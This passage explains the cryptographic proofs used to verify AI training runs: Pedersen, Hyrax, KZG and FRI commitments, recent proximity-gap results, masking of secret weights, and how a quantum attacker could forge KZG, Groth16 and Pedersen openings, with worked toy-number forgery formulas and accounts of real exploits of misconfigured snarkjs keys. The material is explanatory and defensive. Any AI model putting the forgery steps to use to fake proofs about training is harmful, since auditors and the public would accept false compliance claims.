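Suppose that K = 10G, but nobody knows this. The commitment to m = 3 with r = 5 is 53G. But 53G is also the commitment to 13 with r = 4, and for every other m there is exactly one r that fits. So nobody can learn anything about m from the point, even with unlimited computing power. Binding is weaker because it holds only if the trainer can't find a second pair of values. A trainer that found both (3, 5) and (13, 4) could solve 3 + 5k = 13 + 4k to get k = 10, the discrete logarithm of K. The example shows why hiding is perfect for Pedersen commitments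 with random blinding, which agrees with Sharma and with Liang and colleagues. Liao and colleagues instead describe the hiding in their system as computational and dependent on discrete logarithms.

A single Pedersen commitment can hold a whole row of numbers if each entry has its own base point: C = m₁G₁ + m₂G₂ + … + rK. Hyrax arranges a table as a roughly square matrix and makes one such commitment per row. The matrix A from the first section has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0). To open A(3, 3) modulo 5, the trainer and the auditor proceed as follows.

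1. The coordinate x = 3 gives the two rows the weights 1 − 3 and 3, which are both 3 modulo 5.
2. The trainer adds up the rows with these weights and gets 3·(0, 1) + 3·(2, 0) = (1, 3).
3. The auditor adds up the two row commitments with the same weights. The result is a commitment to (1, 3), although the auditor has seen neither row.
4. The coordinate y = 3 gives the columns the weights 3 and 3. The value is 1·3 + 3·3 = 12, which is 2 modulo 5, as required.

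In step 4, the trainer uses an *inner-product argument* instead of sending (1, 3), because sending the row would reveal information about the weights. The argument proves the value of a weighted sum of hidden numbers by repeatedly halving the row. For the row (1, 3) and the weights (3, 3), the trainer first commits to the two cross products, 3·3 = 4 and 1·3 = 3 modulo 5. The auditor then picks a random number, say 2, whose inverse modulo 5 is 3. The row shrinks to 1 + 2·3 = 2 and the weights shrink to 3 + 3·3 = 2. Their product, 4, must equal the old sum plus 2 times the first cross product and 3 times the second, which is 2 + 2·4 + 3·3 = 19, or 4 modulo 5. The argument needs no pairing, and a row of 4,096 entries takes 12 such rounds with two points each, or about 1.2 KB in total.

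Hyrax needs no secret setup, but its commitments are larger and the auditor has to do more work. For a 4096×4096 matrix, the commitment consists of 4,096 points, or about 197 KB on BLS12-381, compared with 48 bytes for KZG. Liao and colleagues report commitments of 136 to 233 MB for a single fine-tuning step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Stacking matrices before committing reduces the total, because a commitment's size grows only with the square root of the number of entries. In *zkDL*'s experiments on a network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64, the commitments took 750 KB per training step when the prover handled every operation separately, and 8.7 KB per step when it combined 1,024 steps.

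Commitment size may matter less once the rest of the proof is included. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block with Hyrax and with KZG, and the proofs were between 0.90 and 0.96 MB with either scheme.

### What current neural-network provers rest on

zkLLM proves inference by language models. DeepProve proves inference for whole generated texts, using HyperKZG, a version of KZG for polynomials in many variables. ZKTorch is a compiler that assembles proofs from blocks based on KZG. The prover in *zkLoRA* is also called VeriLoRA.

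| Prover | What it proves | Largest model | Commitment and curve | Secret setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Inference | 13 billion parameters | Hyrax-style, BLS12-381 | No |
| VeriLoRA | One low-rank fine-tuning step | 13 billion | Hyrax-style, BLS12-381 | No |
| zkLLMPoT | A property of a finished checkpoint | 13 billion, from measurements of single operators | Hyrax-style, BLS12-381 | No |
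| zkDL | Training steps | 10 million | Hyrax-style, BLS12-381 | No |
| DeepProve | Inference | 270 million | HyperKZG, BN254 | Yes |
| ZKTorch | Compiled neural networks | One block, as Xia and colleagues ran it | KZG, BN254 | Yes |

None of the three provers that reach 13 billion parameters has a trapdoor, so users don't have to trust a setup ceremony, but the provers' security still depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. An auditor can't tell from the curve's name whether a prover uses pairings. BLS12-381 was designed for pairings, but a Hyrax-style prover uses it only as a group of points. Such a prover could run on an ordinary curve with 32-byte points, which would make its commitments a third smaller.

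This four-to-two pattern is weaker evidence for Hyrax over KZG than it seems, because the four Hyrax provers are closely related. Haochen Sun is first author of both zkLLM and *zkDL*. VeriLoRA extends zkLLM's lookup method to gradients, and zkLLMPoT reuses zkLLM's GPU code for curve arithmetic. DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration that Xia and colleagues tried, but they attribute this to memory allocation and a software defect, not to its commitment scheme.

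Xia and colleagues looked for a hash-based prover that runs a large language model from end to end and found none. They do list one claim from the vendor Attestable, which reports in a blog post without peer review that it proved inference for Gemma 4 at 53 tokens per second, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters, making it larger than any model in the table. Xia and colleagues did not measure this system themselves.

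## Proofs built on hash functions

A Merkle tree can open only the entries of a list, but the auditor needs to check a polynomial's value at any point they choose. Hash-based proofs make this possible with an error-correcting code. The trainer commits to many more values of the polynomial than are needed to determine it. A false polynomial then differs from the true one at most positions, so the auditor is likely to detect it by testing a few at random. An opening takes hundreds of kilobytes, compared with about one kilobyte for KZG.

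### From a training run to a Merkle root

A STARK starts from a table of the computation's successive states. The one-weight model from earlier replaces its weight θ with θ/2 + 2 at every step, so the weight goes from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5. Modulo 17, one half is 9, so 3.5 becomes 12.

1. The trainer writes down the *execution trace*, here a single column with the rows 0, 2, 3 and 12. Twice the next weight must always equal the current weight plus 4.
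2. The trainer labels the rows with the powers of 4 modulo 17, which are 1, 4, 16 and 13, and finds the polynomial of degree below 4 that passes through the trace: T(X) = 5X + 10X² + 2X³. Multiplying a label by 4 gives the label of the next row.
3. The update rule becomes c(X) = 2T(4X) − T(X) − 4. This must be zero at 1, 4 and 16 (the last row has no successor), so (X − 1)(X − 4)(X − 16) must divide it. Here the quotient is the constant −1. If the third weight were 5, c(4) would be 4 and the division would leave a remainder.
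4. The trainer evaluates T and the quotient at all 16 nonzero numbers. This is *Reed–Solomon encoding*. Four values are enough to determine T, so the *rate* of the code is ρ = 4/16 = 1/4.
5. The trainer commits to the resulting lists with Merkle trees.

The auditor can now check the rule at a random position, say 2. The trainer opens T(2) = 15 and T(8) = 4, which give c(2) = 8 − 15 − 4 = 6 modulo 17. The divisor at 2 is 11, and 6/11 is 16, or −1, which matches the committed quotient. A second quotient, T(X)/(X − 1), shows in the same way that the first weight was 0.

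These checks prove nothing if the trainer can fill the lists freely, because the trainer could take any list of T values and compute a matching "quotient" at each position. The auditor also has to know that the lists come from low-degree polynomials.

Real traces have many columns and up to millions of rows. This format suits computations that repeat one small step, such as executing instructions on a virtual processor, but not large matrix products, which would take one row per multiplication. A hash-based prover for neural networks can instead use sumcheck for the products and the error-correcting code only for the commitment.

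### Folding a polynomial down to a constant

FRI, which Ben-Sasson, Bentov, Horesh and Riabzev published in 2018, tests whether a committed list is close to the values of a low-degree polynomial. Take f(X) = 1 + 2X + 3X² + … + 8X⁷ modulo 17, committed at the 16 nonzero numbers. The trainer separates the even and odd powers, f(X) = E(X²) + X·O(X²). The auditor sends a random number β, and the trainer commits to E + βO. This polynomial has half as many coefficients and needs only half as many points, because x and −x have the same square. With the challenges 3, 5 and 2, three rounds give:

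- 7 + 15X + 6X² + 14X³, on 8 points
- 14 + 8X, on 4 points
- the constant 13.

The auditor then checks a random position in all the lists. Two neighbouring lists fit together if

f₁(x²) = (f(x) + f(−x))/2 + β·(f(x) − f(−x))/(2x).

At x = 2, the trainer opens f(2) = 8 and f(15) = 3. The formula gives 5, which must be the second list's entry at 4. That entry's partner, at 13, is 14, and the two give 6 for the third list's entry at 16. The partner of that entry, at 1, is 5, and the two give 13, the final constant.

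If the trainer had changed f(2) to 9, the first fold would give 2 instead of 5, but the auditor would notice only by querying one particular pair out of eight. FRI can't rule out a few wrong entries, but it shows that the list agrees with a low-degree polynomial in most positions. If only one such polynomial is close enough to the list, the trainer has committed to that polynomial.

FRI also provides the polynomial commitment that sumcheck needs. To prove that T(z) = y, the trainer runs FRI on the same quotient as in KZG, (T(X) − y)/(X − z). Related schemes provide commitments for polynomials in many variables.

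### How many queries, and how many bytes

Suppose the committed list differs from every low-degree polynomial on at least a fraction δ of the positions. Each query then misses the difference with probability at most about 1 − δ, and t queries all miss it with probability at most about (1 − δ)ᵗ. The number of queries needed therefore depends on the largest δ for which this argument holds.

Up to δ = (1 − ρ)/2, the *unique-decoding* range, at most one polynomial is within δ of a list. Up to the *Johnson bound*, δ = 1 − √ρ, there may be several, but never many. Beyond *capacity*, δ = 1 − ρ, the number can grow exponentially. If many polynomials are close, a cheating trainer has many chances that one of them will pass the later checks.

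The sizes in the table are for opening a commitment to a 4096×4096 matrix at rate 1/4, assuming that FRI folds 16 values into one in each round and that each value takes 20 bytes. Each query then requires six groups of 16 values (1,920 bytes) and 72 Merkle-path hashes of 32 bytes each (2,304 bytes).

| Range at rate 1/4 | Largest δ | Bits per query | Queries for 128 bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
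| Up to capacity (conjecture) | 3/4 | 2 | 64 | 270 KB |
| Up to the Johnson bound | 1/2 | 1 | 128 | 541 KB |
| Unique decoding | 3/8 | 0.68 | 189 | 798 KB |

Real proofs are somewhat smaller because Merkle paths share their upper hashes. But they also need more queries, because the soundness theorems hold only up to slightly below the Johnson bound. If each query misses a cheating prover with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, 128-bit security takes 149 queries instead of 128. All these security levels are for classical attackers.

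The trainer can make proofs smaller by doing more work. At rate 1/16, each query gives 2 bits of security at the Johnson bound, so 64 queries suffice and the opening shrinks to about 295 KB, but the trainer has to encode and hash four times as many values. The trainer can also use *grinding*, which means finding a number whose hash starts with, say, 20 zero bits before learning the query positions. A cheater would have to repeat this search for every attempt, so grinding replaces 20 of the original 128 queries.

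### The proximity-gap conjectures

In FRI, a trainer with a bad list can hope for a lucky challenge β that makes the folded list close to a low-degree polynomial. A *proximity gap* theorem shows that if more than a certain number of challenges are lucky, both halves of the list were already close to low-degree polynomials, so a bad list can have only a limited number of lucky challenges. The chance of getting one is the number of lucky challenges divided by the field size q. In 2020, Ben-Sasson, Carmon and three co-authors proved such gaps up to the Johnson bound and conjectured that they hold up to capacity. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, many projects then chose their parameters as if the conjecture were true.

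In November 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the conjecture, along with related ones from the papers on WHIR and DEEP-FRI, two relatives of FRI. It suggested weaker versions and proved that a sufficiently strong proximity gap would imply a bound on the number of close polynomials, which was a long-standing open problem. That same week, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) showed that up to the Johnson bound, the number of lucky challenges grows at most in proportion to the list length n, improving on the earlier bound of n². It also showed that at or beyond the Johnson bound, some codes have at least about n^1.99 lucky challenges.

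Those results left open whether the conjecture might hold over prime fields. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) and *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) show that it fails there too. Kambiré worked out a sketch by two of the other three researchers. A small version of the construction works in the field modulo 17. Let "low degree" mean at most 4, and let the two halves be X¹² and X⁸ on the 16 nonzero numbers. For the challenge 1, the combination X¹² + X⁸ equals −X⁴ − 1 at 12 of the 16 points. The challenges 4, 13 and 16 also give agreement at 12 points. X⁸ alone, however, agrees with no polynomial of degree 4 or less at more than 8 points. So 4 of the 17 challenges are lucky even though one half is far from low degree. In long codes, the number of lucky challenges can exceed any chosen power of n if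 δ is within about 1/log n of capacity.

A positive result followed in September 2026. An entrant for an Ethereum Foundation prize on these questions had bounded the number of close polynomials about ten positions beyond the Johnson bound, for one code of length 2¹⁸. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues generalized the idea, with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (2026). They showed that over prime fields, the number of close polynomials stays below a fixed power of n at any fixed distance below capacity. Jeronimo then proved the corresponding proximity gap in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (2026), with at most n^C lucky challenges, where C depends on the distance to capacity.

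The negative and positive results are consistent because C grows as δ approaches capacity. The size of C matters most to a developer. If C were 10, a list of 2²⁶ values would have up to 2²⁶⁰ lucky challenges, and 128-bit security would need a field of 388 bits. Jeronimo does not claim that the constants are practical. Goyal and Guruswami (2025) had already proved gaps close to capacity for random evaluation points, but FRI needs points that pair up as x and −x.

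The type of field now matters too. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) states both positive theorems for fields whose characteristic (the prime p on which they are built) is larger than the number of coefficients. Binary fields, where p = 2, don't qualify. According to *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026), Dao, Kominers, Thaler and Zheng ruled out a general bound of this kind beyond the Johnson bound for binary fields.

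Chiesa and colleagues worked below the Johnson bound and reduced the number of lucky challenges. For a list of 2²⁰ values over a 128-bit field, ordinary folding only guarantees that the chance of a lucky challenge is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁸, however many queries the auditor makes. They multiply the second half by α + βx instead of a single random number, which lowers this bound to about 2⁻¹²² when the distance is kept slightly below the Johnson bound. In a toy protocol with 160 queries, a 136-bit field is then enough instead of a 160-bit one, and the trainer's response shrinks from 80 to 68 KiB. The AI model GPT-6 Astra produced all the proofs. The researchers checked them and formalized the main theorem in the proof assistant Lean, but not all of the extensions. Most of these results are in preprints only weeks or months old, so a trainer whose proof must last for years would be safer with parameters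 that the older theorems support.

zkSecurity estimates that adjusting to the refutation makes proofs 2–3% larger if developers move to the nearest parameters not yet refuted, and doubles their size if they move to fully proven ones. In both cases, the prover's time hardly changes, because it depends mainly on the rate. The Ethereum Foundation has chosen proven security as its goal. According to *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, in the trade publication CryptoSlate, the foundation wants 128 bits of provable security and proofs of at most 300 KB by the end of 2026, and accepts 100 bits until then. The estimates above suggest that this target is tight, since at the Johnson bound, opening the matrix alone takes 541 KB at rate 1/4 and just under 300 KB at rate 1/16.

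A proven bound applies only to a program that implements the protocol correctly. The developers of Plonky3, a widely used library for such proofs, found two bugs in its FRI verifier. In one, the verifier left out a random factor when folding lists of different lengths. The blockchain project Scroll needed an emergency upgrade, according to its Security Council. *Isabelle/STARK* (2026) formalizes a STARK and its error bounds in a proof assistant, which can catch mistakes in the protocol's design but not necessarily in a separate implementation.

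### Small fields and the choice of hash

Hash-based provers don't need the 256-bit numbers that curve-based provers require for the curve's security, so many use fields whose elements fit into a 32-bit machine word. The two best known are Mersenne31, with p = 2³¹ − 1, and Baby Bear, with p = 15·2²⁷ + 1.

FRI needs point sets that it can halve many times. In Baby Bear, p − 1 is divisible by 2²⁷, so lists can have up to 2²⁷ entries. In Mersenne31, p − 1 is divisible by 2 only once, so Circle STARKs instead use the 2³¹ points with x² + y² = 1.

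A 31-bit number is too small to serve as a random challenge, because a cheater could get a lucky one within a few billion attempts. Provers therefore store the trace in the small field but draw challenges from an *extension field*, where each element combines several small numbers, much as a complex number combines two real ones. With five Baby Bear numbers (20 bytes) per element, the extension field has about 2¹⁵⁴ elements. For a list of n = 2²⁶ values, the old bound of n² lucky challenges gave about 102 bits of security, while the new bound of n gives about 128 if constant factors are ignored. With four numbers per element, even the new bound gives less than 100 bits.

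Small fields also limit the model's arithmetic. The product of two signed 8-bit integers has a magnitude of at most 2¹⁴, so a sum of 4,096 such products stays below 2²⁷ and fits into 31 bits. With 16-bit integers, the sum of just two products can overflow. Training often needs the finer precision of larger integers, as the fixed-point experiments with ZkAudit showed, so a prover would have to split these numbers into parts.

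Developers choose between two kinds of hash for the Merkle trees. Xia and colleagues contrast BLAKE3, which works on bits, with Poseidon2, which uses additions and multiplications in a field. Processors run BLAKE3 quickly, but proving that it was computed correctly requires many equations. Poseidon2 runs more slowly but takes much less computation to prove, which matters when one proof has to verify another. It is also newer, and cryptanalysts have studied it less.

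Hashing and encoding are slow at the scale of language models. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that takes 463 seconds on a server CPU to commit to and prove one polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients. At that rate, 13 billion weights would take about six hours.

### Other tests and other codes

STIR and WHIR keep Reed–Solomon codes but reduce the number of queries. In FRI, the rate stays the same in every round, so each query must continue through all the lists. STIR moves the folded polynomial to a new list that shrinks more slowly than the polynomial's degree. The rate therefore falls each round, so each query adds more bits of security and later rounds need fewer queries. In STIR's published comparison, its proofs are 1.25 to 2.46 times smaller than FRI's, with similar running times.

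WHIR adds a form of sumcheck, so it can directly open polynomials in many variables, as the neural-network provers described earlier require. For 2²² coefficients at 100 bits of security, its published figures are 1.2 seconds to commit and open, 63 KiB of communication and 0.36 milliseconds to verify. CryptoSlate gives a factor of about 1.95 between older FRI-style proofs and WHIR's at 128 bits. Any such figure that assumes security up to capacity needs recalculating.

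Ligero, from 2017, uses a simpler method with the same arrangement as Hyrax. The trainer writes the values as a square table, encodes each row, and hashes each column of the encoded table into one leaf of a Merkle tree. Take the table with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0) modulo 5, and encode a row (a, b) as the values of a + bt for t = 0 to 4. The rows become (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 2). To open A(3, 3), the trainer again combines the rows with the weights 3 and 3 and sends (1, 3), whose encoding is (1, 4, 2, 0, 3). The auditor opens a random column, say t = 2, which contains 2 and 2. It computes 3·2 + 3·2 = 12, which is 2 modulo 5 and matches the encoding at t = 2. Hyrax could do this check for all columns at once because its commitments can be added, but Ligero has to check random columns because hashes can't be added.

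For the 4096×4096 matrix, each opened column has 4,096 entries of 4 bytes each, or 16 KB. The opening consists of 128 columns, their Merkle paths and the combined rows, and totals about 2.3 MB, more than four times the FRI estimate at the same security.

Brakedown replaces the Reed–Solomon code with one that the trainer can compute in time proportional to the input and over any sufficiently large field. This code has a smaller distance between codewords, so the auditor must open more columns and the proofs are larger. Orion uses a second proof to shrink the proofs. For a circuit with 2²⁰ multiplications, it reports a proving time of 3.09 seconds and a proof size of 1.5 MB, about a tenth of Brakedown's. Cryptographers later demonstrated practical attacks on Orion's protocol and proposed a repair, so these figures are for an insecure protocol.

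### Keeping the weights secret

None of the steps so far makes a STARK zero-knowledge. Every query reveals true values of T, and each value gives a linear equation in the entries of the secret trace. In the four-row example, an auditor who sees T at any four points can reconstruct the polynomial and read off every weight.

With large models, the leak is slower but still serious. In the 4096×4096 example, 128 queries reveal 2,048 values. An auditor who suspects that the matrix comes from a particular public model could confirm it with one of those values. If the trainer keeps proving statements about the same frozen matrix with new random queries, the auditor could reconstruct the whole matrix after roughly 9,400 proofs. A long fine-tuning run with one proof per step could exceed that number.

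A trainer can prevent this with three kinds of randomness. The first masks the trace. In the small example, the trainer replaces T(X) with T(X) + (X⁴ − 1)·R(X), where R is a random polynomial. The added term is zero at the labels 1, 4, 13 and 16, so it doesn't affect the trace or the update rule. At x = 2, the opened value becomes 15 + 15R(2), which can be any number modulo 17. R needs at least one random coefficient for each value the auditor will see. The trainer must also commit only to values at points outside the trace, since a query at the label 4 would still reveal the weight 2. The second kind is a random polynomial added to the one that FRI tests, which protects the folded lists. The third is a secret random string in each Merkle leaf, as described earlier.

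Masking the large matrix adds a few thousand random coefficients to the original 16.8 million. If the number of entries is already a power of two, the trainer may have to double the list or split it to make room. Many blockchain systems labeled "zk" omit masking because their transactions are public and they need only short proofs. A trainer who uses such a prover for secret weights would have to add all three kinds of masking.

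## What a quantum computer could forge and what would stay secret

Curve-based proofs are secure only while discrete logarithms are hard to compute. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that computes them efficiently. An attacker who runs it once on a proof system's public parameters can then use an ordinary laptop to forge proofs of false claims about training, for as long as auditors accept those parameters. But existing proofs still keep the weights secret if the trainers who made them used proper blinding.

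### What Shor's algorithm returns

In the same group of 101 points, let P = 7G, where the attacker doesn't know the 7. The algorithm uses the function f(a, b) = aG + bP, which equals (a + 7b)G. Its value stays the same when a falls by 7 and b rises by 1, so finding that repetition reveals the 7.

1. The quantum computer prepares a superposition of all pairs (a, b) and computes f on it.
2. Measuring the result leaves only the pairs with one particular value of f. They form a regular pattern with steps of (−7, 1).
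3. A quantum Fourier transform followed by a measurement turns this pattern into a random pair (u, v) with v = 7u modulo 101, for example (5, 35).
4. An ordinary computer divides v by u and gets 7.

Adding curve points in step 1 takes most of the computation. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimate that a fast quantum computer with under half a million physical qubits would take minutes to break a 256-bit curve. They expect BN254 to be only moderately harder. BLS12-381, which most of the provers for large models use, may require a somewhat larger machine, but they still expect the first quantum computers that can attack such curves to break it.

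The attacker needs only public points, so the attack works even if the trainer has never published a proof. Each run of the quantum algorithm returns the exponent of one point. Applied to the commitment C = 52G, it returns 52, which contains far less information than the committed polynomial.

### Opening a KZG commitment to a false value

In KZG, the auditor checks that e(C − yG, G′) = e(π, tG′ − zG′), where an honest trainer gets the proof point π by polynomial division. An attacker who has recovered t from G and tG can choose any value y′ and divide by a number instead:

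π′ = (C − y′G)/(t − z).

Pairing π′ with (t − z)G′ gives the same result as pairing C − y′G with G′, so the auditor accepts. In the earlier example, t = 7, p = X² + 3, C = 52G and p(2) = 7. To claim falsely that p(2) = 50, the attacker computes (52 − 50)/(7 − 2) = 2/5, which is 61 modulo 101, and sends 61G. The auditor compares e(2G, G′) with e(61G, 5G′). The first is e(G, G′)^2 and the second is e(G, G′)^305, which are equal because 305 is 2 modulo 101.

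The formula uses the commitment C but not the polynomial p, so an outsider who knows t can also open commitments that somebody else published, for example to "prove" that a competitor's committed training set contains stolen records. An auditor could demand the competitor's signature on every proof, but if it is an elliptic-curve signature, the attacker could forge it with one more run of the quantum computer.

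A single false opening can make the auditor accept a false claim about a whole computation, because sumcheck reduces the claim to a few evaluations at the end. In the 2×2 example from the first section, the trainer had one wrong entry in the product and sent the false polynomial 3 + 2z + 2z². Suppose the auditor picks z = 4. The false polynomial equals 3 there, so the auditor checks that A(3, 4)·B(4, 2) is 3 modulo 5. The true values are A(3, 4) = 4 and B(4, 2) = 0, so honest openings would give 0 and expose the false claim. If the trainer opens A correctly but opens B(4, 2) as 2, the check passes, since 4·2 is 3 modulo 5.

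In the multivariate version of KZG, the attacker needs only one of the secrets, such as t₁. For a 4096×4096 matrix, the attacker sets 23 of the 24 quotient points to zero and the remaining one to (C − y′G)/(t₁ − z₁), which accounts for the whole discrepancy.

### A Groth16 proof without a witness

For a Groth16 proof, the auditor checks that

e(A, B) = e(αG, βG′) · e(P, γG′) · e(C, δG′),

where P encodes the public inputs. The attacker copies A = αG and B = βG′ from the public verification key. The left side then equals the first factor on the right, and the other two factors have to cancel each other. They do if C = −(γ/δ)P. The only missing number is the ratio γ/δ, which is the discrete logarithm between two points in the same key. One run per verification key is enough.

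The toy key from before had α = 5, β = 4 and δ = 3. Let γ = 2, and let the attacker claim to know a number whose square is 2 modulo 101. No such number exists. For this public input, P = (2/γ)G = G. The attacker sends

- A = 5G
- B = 4G′
- C = −(2/3)G = 33G.

The left side has exponent 20. The right side has 20 + 1·2 + 33·3 = 121, which is also 20 modulo 101.

Each system of equations has its own key, but that offers little protection if many keys come from the same first ceremony, which fixes t, α and β. The toy key includes the bundled point ((α + β)/δ)G = 3G. An attacker who knows α and β can divide this point by α + β = 9 to get (1/δ)G = 34G, then multiply by −2 to reach the same 33G without computing δ. Real keys contain similar points that also depend on t, so an attacker who computes three discrete logarithms, for t, α and β, can forge proofs for every system of equations built on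 that ceremony.

Such forgeries are possible because of how zero-knowledge is defined. A proof reveals nothing about the witness if someone without the witness could have produced it, and in a non-interactive system that person needs something a cheating trainer lacks. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* defines a simulator that receives the trapdoor and the statement, but no witness, and returns a proof. Perfect zero-knowledge means that these simulated proofs have exactly the same distribution as real ones. In Groth16, the simulator also produces accepted proofs of false statements, so anyone who recovers the trapdoor can use it to forge proofs.

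An auditor cannot recognize a forgery from the content of the proof. Refusing proofs in which A = αG would not help, because anyone can turn a valid Groth16 proof into a random-looking one, for instance by adding sδG′ to B and sA to C, then doubling A and halving B. With s = 10, the forgery above becomes A = 10G, B = 17G′ and C = 83G, and both sides of the check have exponent 69.

### Forgeries on live contracts

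People have already carried out this forgery, without a quantum computer, against keys whose ratio γ/δ was 1. In the widely used tool snarkjs, γ and δ both start as the base point G′. The second phase of the setup is supposed to multiply δ by a random number. According to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, two blockchain projects skipped that phase, so an attacker could set C = −P.

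According to Rekt, someone emptied Veil Cash, a pool that hides who withdraws which deposit, around 20 February 2026. The attacker's contract made 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ETH in one transaction, each with a forged proof of a deposit that didn't exist. Days later, friendly hackers, one of them from zkSecurity, used the same method to empty the lottery FOOM before a thief could. zkSecurity values the funds they took at about $1.4 to 1.5 million, while Rekt's *Default Settings* (2026) gives $2.26 million. The contracts published α, β and the points for the public inputs, which were all the hackers needed to forge proofs.

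zkSecurity describes these as the first known exploits of deployed zero-knowledge circuits. Neither had anything to do with AI, but they used the same equation and the same cancellation as the quantum attack. For a correctly generated key, Shor's algorithm would supply the ratio that these two projects gave away.

### Why a transparent setup doesn't help

Hyrax-style provers have no trapdoor, but Shor's algorithm finds the number k that links their base points G and K = kG. In the earlier Pedersen example, k was 10, and the point 53G committed to m = 3 with r = 5. A trainer who knows k can open the same point as m = 50 with r = 71, because 50 + 10 × 71 = 760, which is 53 modulo 101.

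Even for a row of 4,096 weights, the trainer needs only one discrete logarithm to falsify an evaluation. For example, the row (1, 3) with the public weights (3, 3) has a true value of 12. To claim 50, the trainer changes the first entry from 1 to 81, since 3·81 + 3·3 = 252, or 50 modulo 101, and lowers r by 8. If K = 10G₁, the commitment doesn't change, because 81 + 10(r − 8) = 1 + 10r. The trainer can then run the inner-product argument with unmodified software, since (81, 3) is now a valid opening.

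Unlike with KZG, an outsider who wants to open someone else's Pedersen commitment needs another quantum run to find that commitment's exponent, because the outsider doesn't know the original m and r. A trainer cheating about its own model knows both and doesn't need the extra run. All four Hyrax-style provers in the earlier table are open to this attack.

Babbush and colleagues come to the same conclusion for cryptocurrencies. They list openly generated Pedersen parameters and Bulletproofs (a proof system built on inner-product arguments) next to KZG among the schemes that one quantum computation would break. But they also write that Zcash's newest private payment protocol, Orchard, removed this vulnerability along with the secret setup. That is hard to reconcile with their list, because Orchard's proof system, Halo 2, uses Pedersen-type commitments with fixed base points. Orchard has no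 secret for a ceremony participant to keep, but a quantum attacker can compute the relation between its base points. Elsewhere, they do say that quantum computers will threaten the soundness of Zcash's proofs.

### One run per system or one run per key

Babbush and colleagues call this type of attack an *on-setup attack*. The attacker runs one offline quantum computation on fixed public parameters and gets a backdoor that works on ordinary computers from then on. The secret fits into 32 bytes, and its owner can sell it to someone who has no quantum computer.

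Attacking signatures takes a separate run for each key. The same paper estimates that one fast machine would need just under nine days to obtain the keys of the 1,000 richest Ethereum accounts. An attacker with 20 machines would need more than nine months to obtain the keys of two thirds of Ethereum's roughly one million validators. Ethereum's data-availability system, however, relies on a single KZG reference string, so one run is enough to attack it.

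An attacker with one quantum computer would need about two months to break the keys of all 10,000 chips in a data centre where each chip signs its own logs, at the nine minutes per key that Babbush and colleagues assume. Forging the proof about the training run takes a single computation. But if one manufacturer's key certifies all the chips, the attacker could break just that key and certify chips that don't exist.

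A new ceremony would close the backdoor only until someone attacked the new parameters, and it would not protect auditors who still accept proofs made under the old ones.

Forged proofs might go unnoticed. Babbush and colleagues describe how an attacker could use them to drain the privacy service Tornado Cash without being detected until the balance reached zero. Zcash limits such damage by keeping a public total for each of its private pools. A false proof about a training run takes no money, so no missing funds would reveal it. The closest equivalent to Zcash's totals is the account of chip-hours described earlier, which could reveal a run too large for the declared hardware but not, for example, forbidden data in a run of the declared size.

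### Why old proofs keep the weights secret

Groth defines soundness only against attackers with limited computing power, but zero-knowledge against all attackers. Under his definition of zero-knowledge, the attacker already has the trapdoor, so recovering it later doesn't help anyone learn the secret data behind an old proof.

The toy key shows why with the statement w² = 9, which has two witnesses modulo 101, 3 and 98. A trainer who blinds A properly sends (α + w + rδ)G for a random r. Suppose the attacker computes the exponent and finds 38. This fits both w = 3 with r = 10, since 5 + 3 + 30 = 38, and w = 98 with r = 12, since 5 + 98 + 36 = 139, which is 38 modulo 101. The same goes for B, and the equation then determines C. Each possible proof is equally likely under either witness, so the attacker can't tell which one the trainer used, even with unlimited computing power.

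Pedersen commitments with uniform blinding hide their contents equally well, for the reason given earlier. No commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding, because perfect hiding requires that openings to other values exist.

Unlike Pedersen commitments, ElGamal commitments would remain impossible to forge with a quantum computer but would lose their secrecy. An ElGamal commitment to m consists of two points, rG and mG + rK, so the commitment to 3 with r = 5 and K = 10G is (5G, 53G). Nobody can ever open it as anything but 3, because 5G fixes r. A quantum attacker can recover the 5 from 5G, subtract 50G from 53G and be left with 3G. Litecoin's private payments include an option to switch from Pedersen to ElGamal, which Babbush and colleagues describe as protecting the money supply but sacrificing privacy. A trainer who made that choice would expose the weights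 in every commitment already published to a quantum attacker.

The proofs that Babbush and colleagues attached to their paper have this asymmetry too. They wanted to show that they had efficient circuits for Shor's algorithm without publishing them. For each circuit, they released a SHA-256 hash and a Groth16 proof that the circuit stayed below stated resource limits and gave correct answers on 9,024 pseudo-random inputs. This resembles a trainer's claim that a hidden run stayed under a compute limit. A quantum computer could forge these proofs, as they acknowledge, but could not use them to reconstruct the circuits.

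### What an unblinded KZG commitment reveals

A quantum attacker learns t and p(t) from an unblinded KZG commitment. For C = 52G and t = 7, a polynomial aX² + bX + c has to satisfy 49a + 7b + c = 52 modulo 101, which is one equation in three unknowns with 10,201 solutions. For a matrix with 16.8 million entries, the commitment gives one equation in 16.8 million unknowns. An unblinded opening adds at most 24 more equations, one for each quotient point, besides the value that the auditor sees anyway.

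The protection depends on the polynomial being large. If the attacker knows that a, b and c lie between 0 and 3, only X² + 3 fits the equation above. A real field element holds about 255 bits, which is more than the 160 bits in a list of twenty 8-bit weights. Nobody could guess such a list by trial, but an attacker who knows t and p(t) could recover it with lattice reduction, a standard method for finding small integer solutions. A trainer who commits separately to a short list of scaling factors therefore needs blinding, even if the large matrices might not need it.

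### Secrets that leak around the proof

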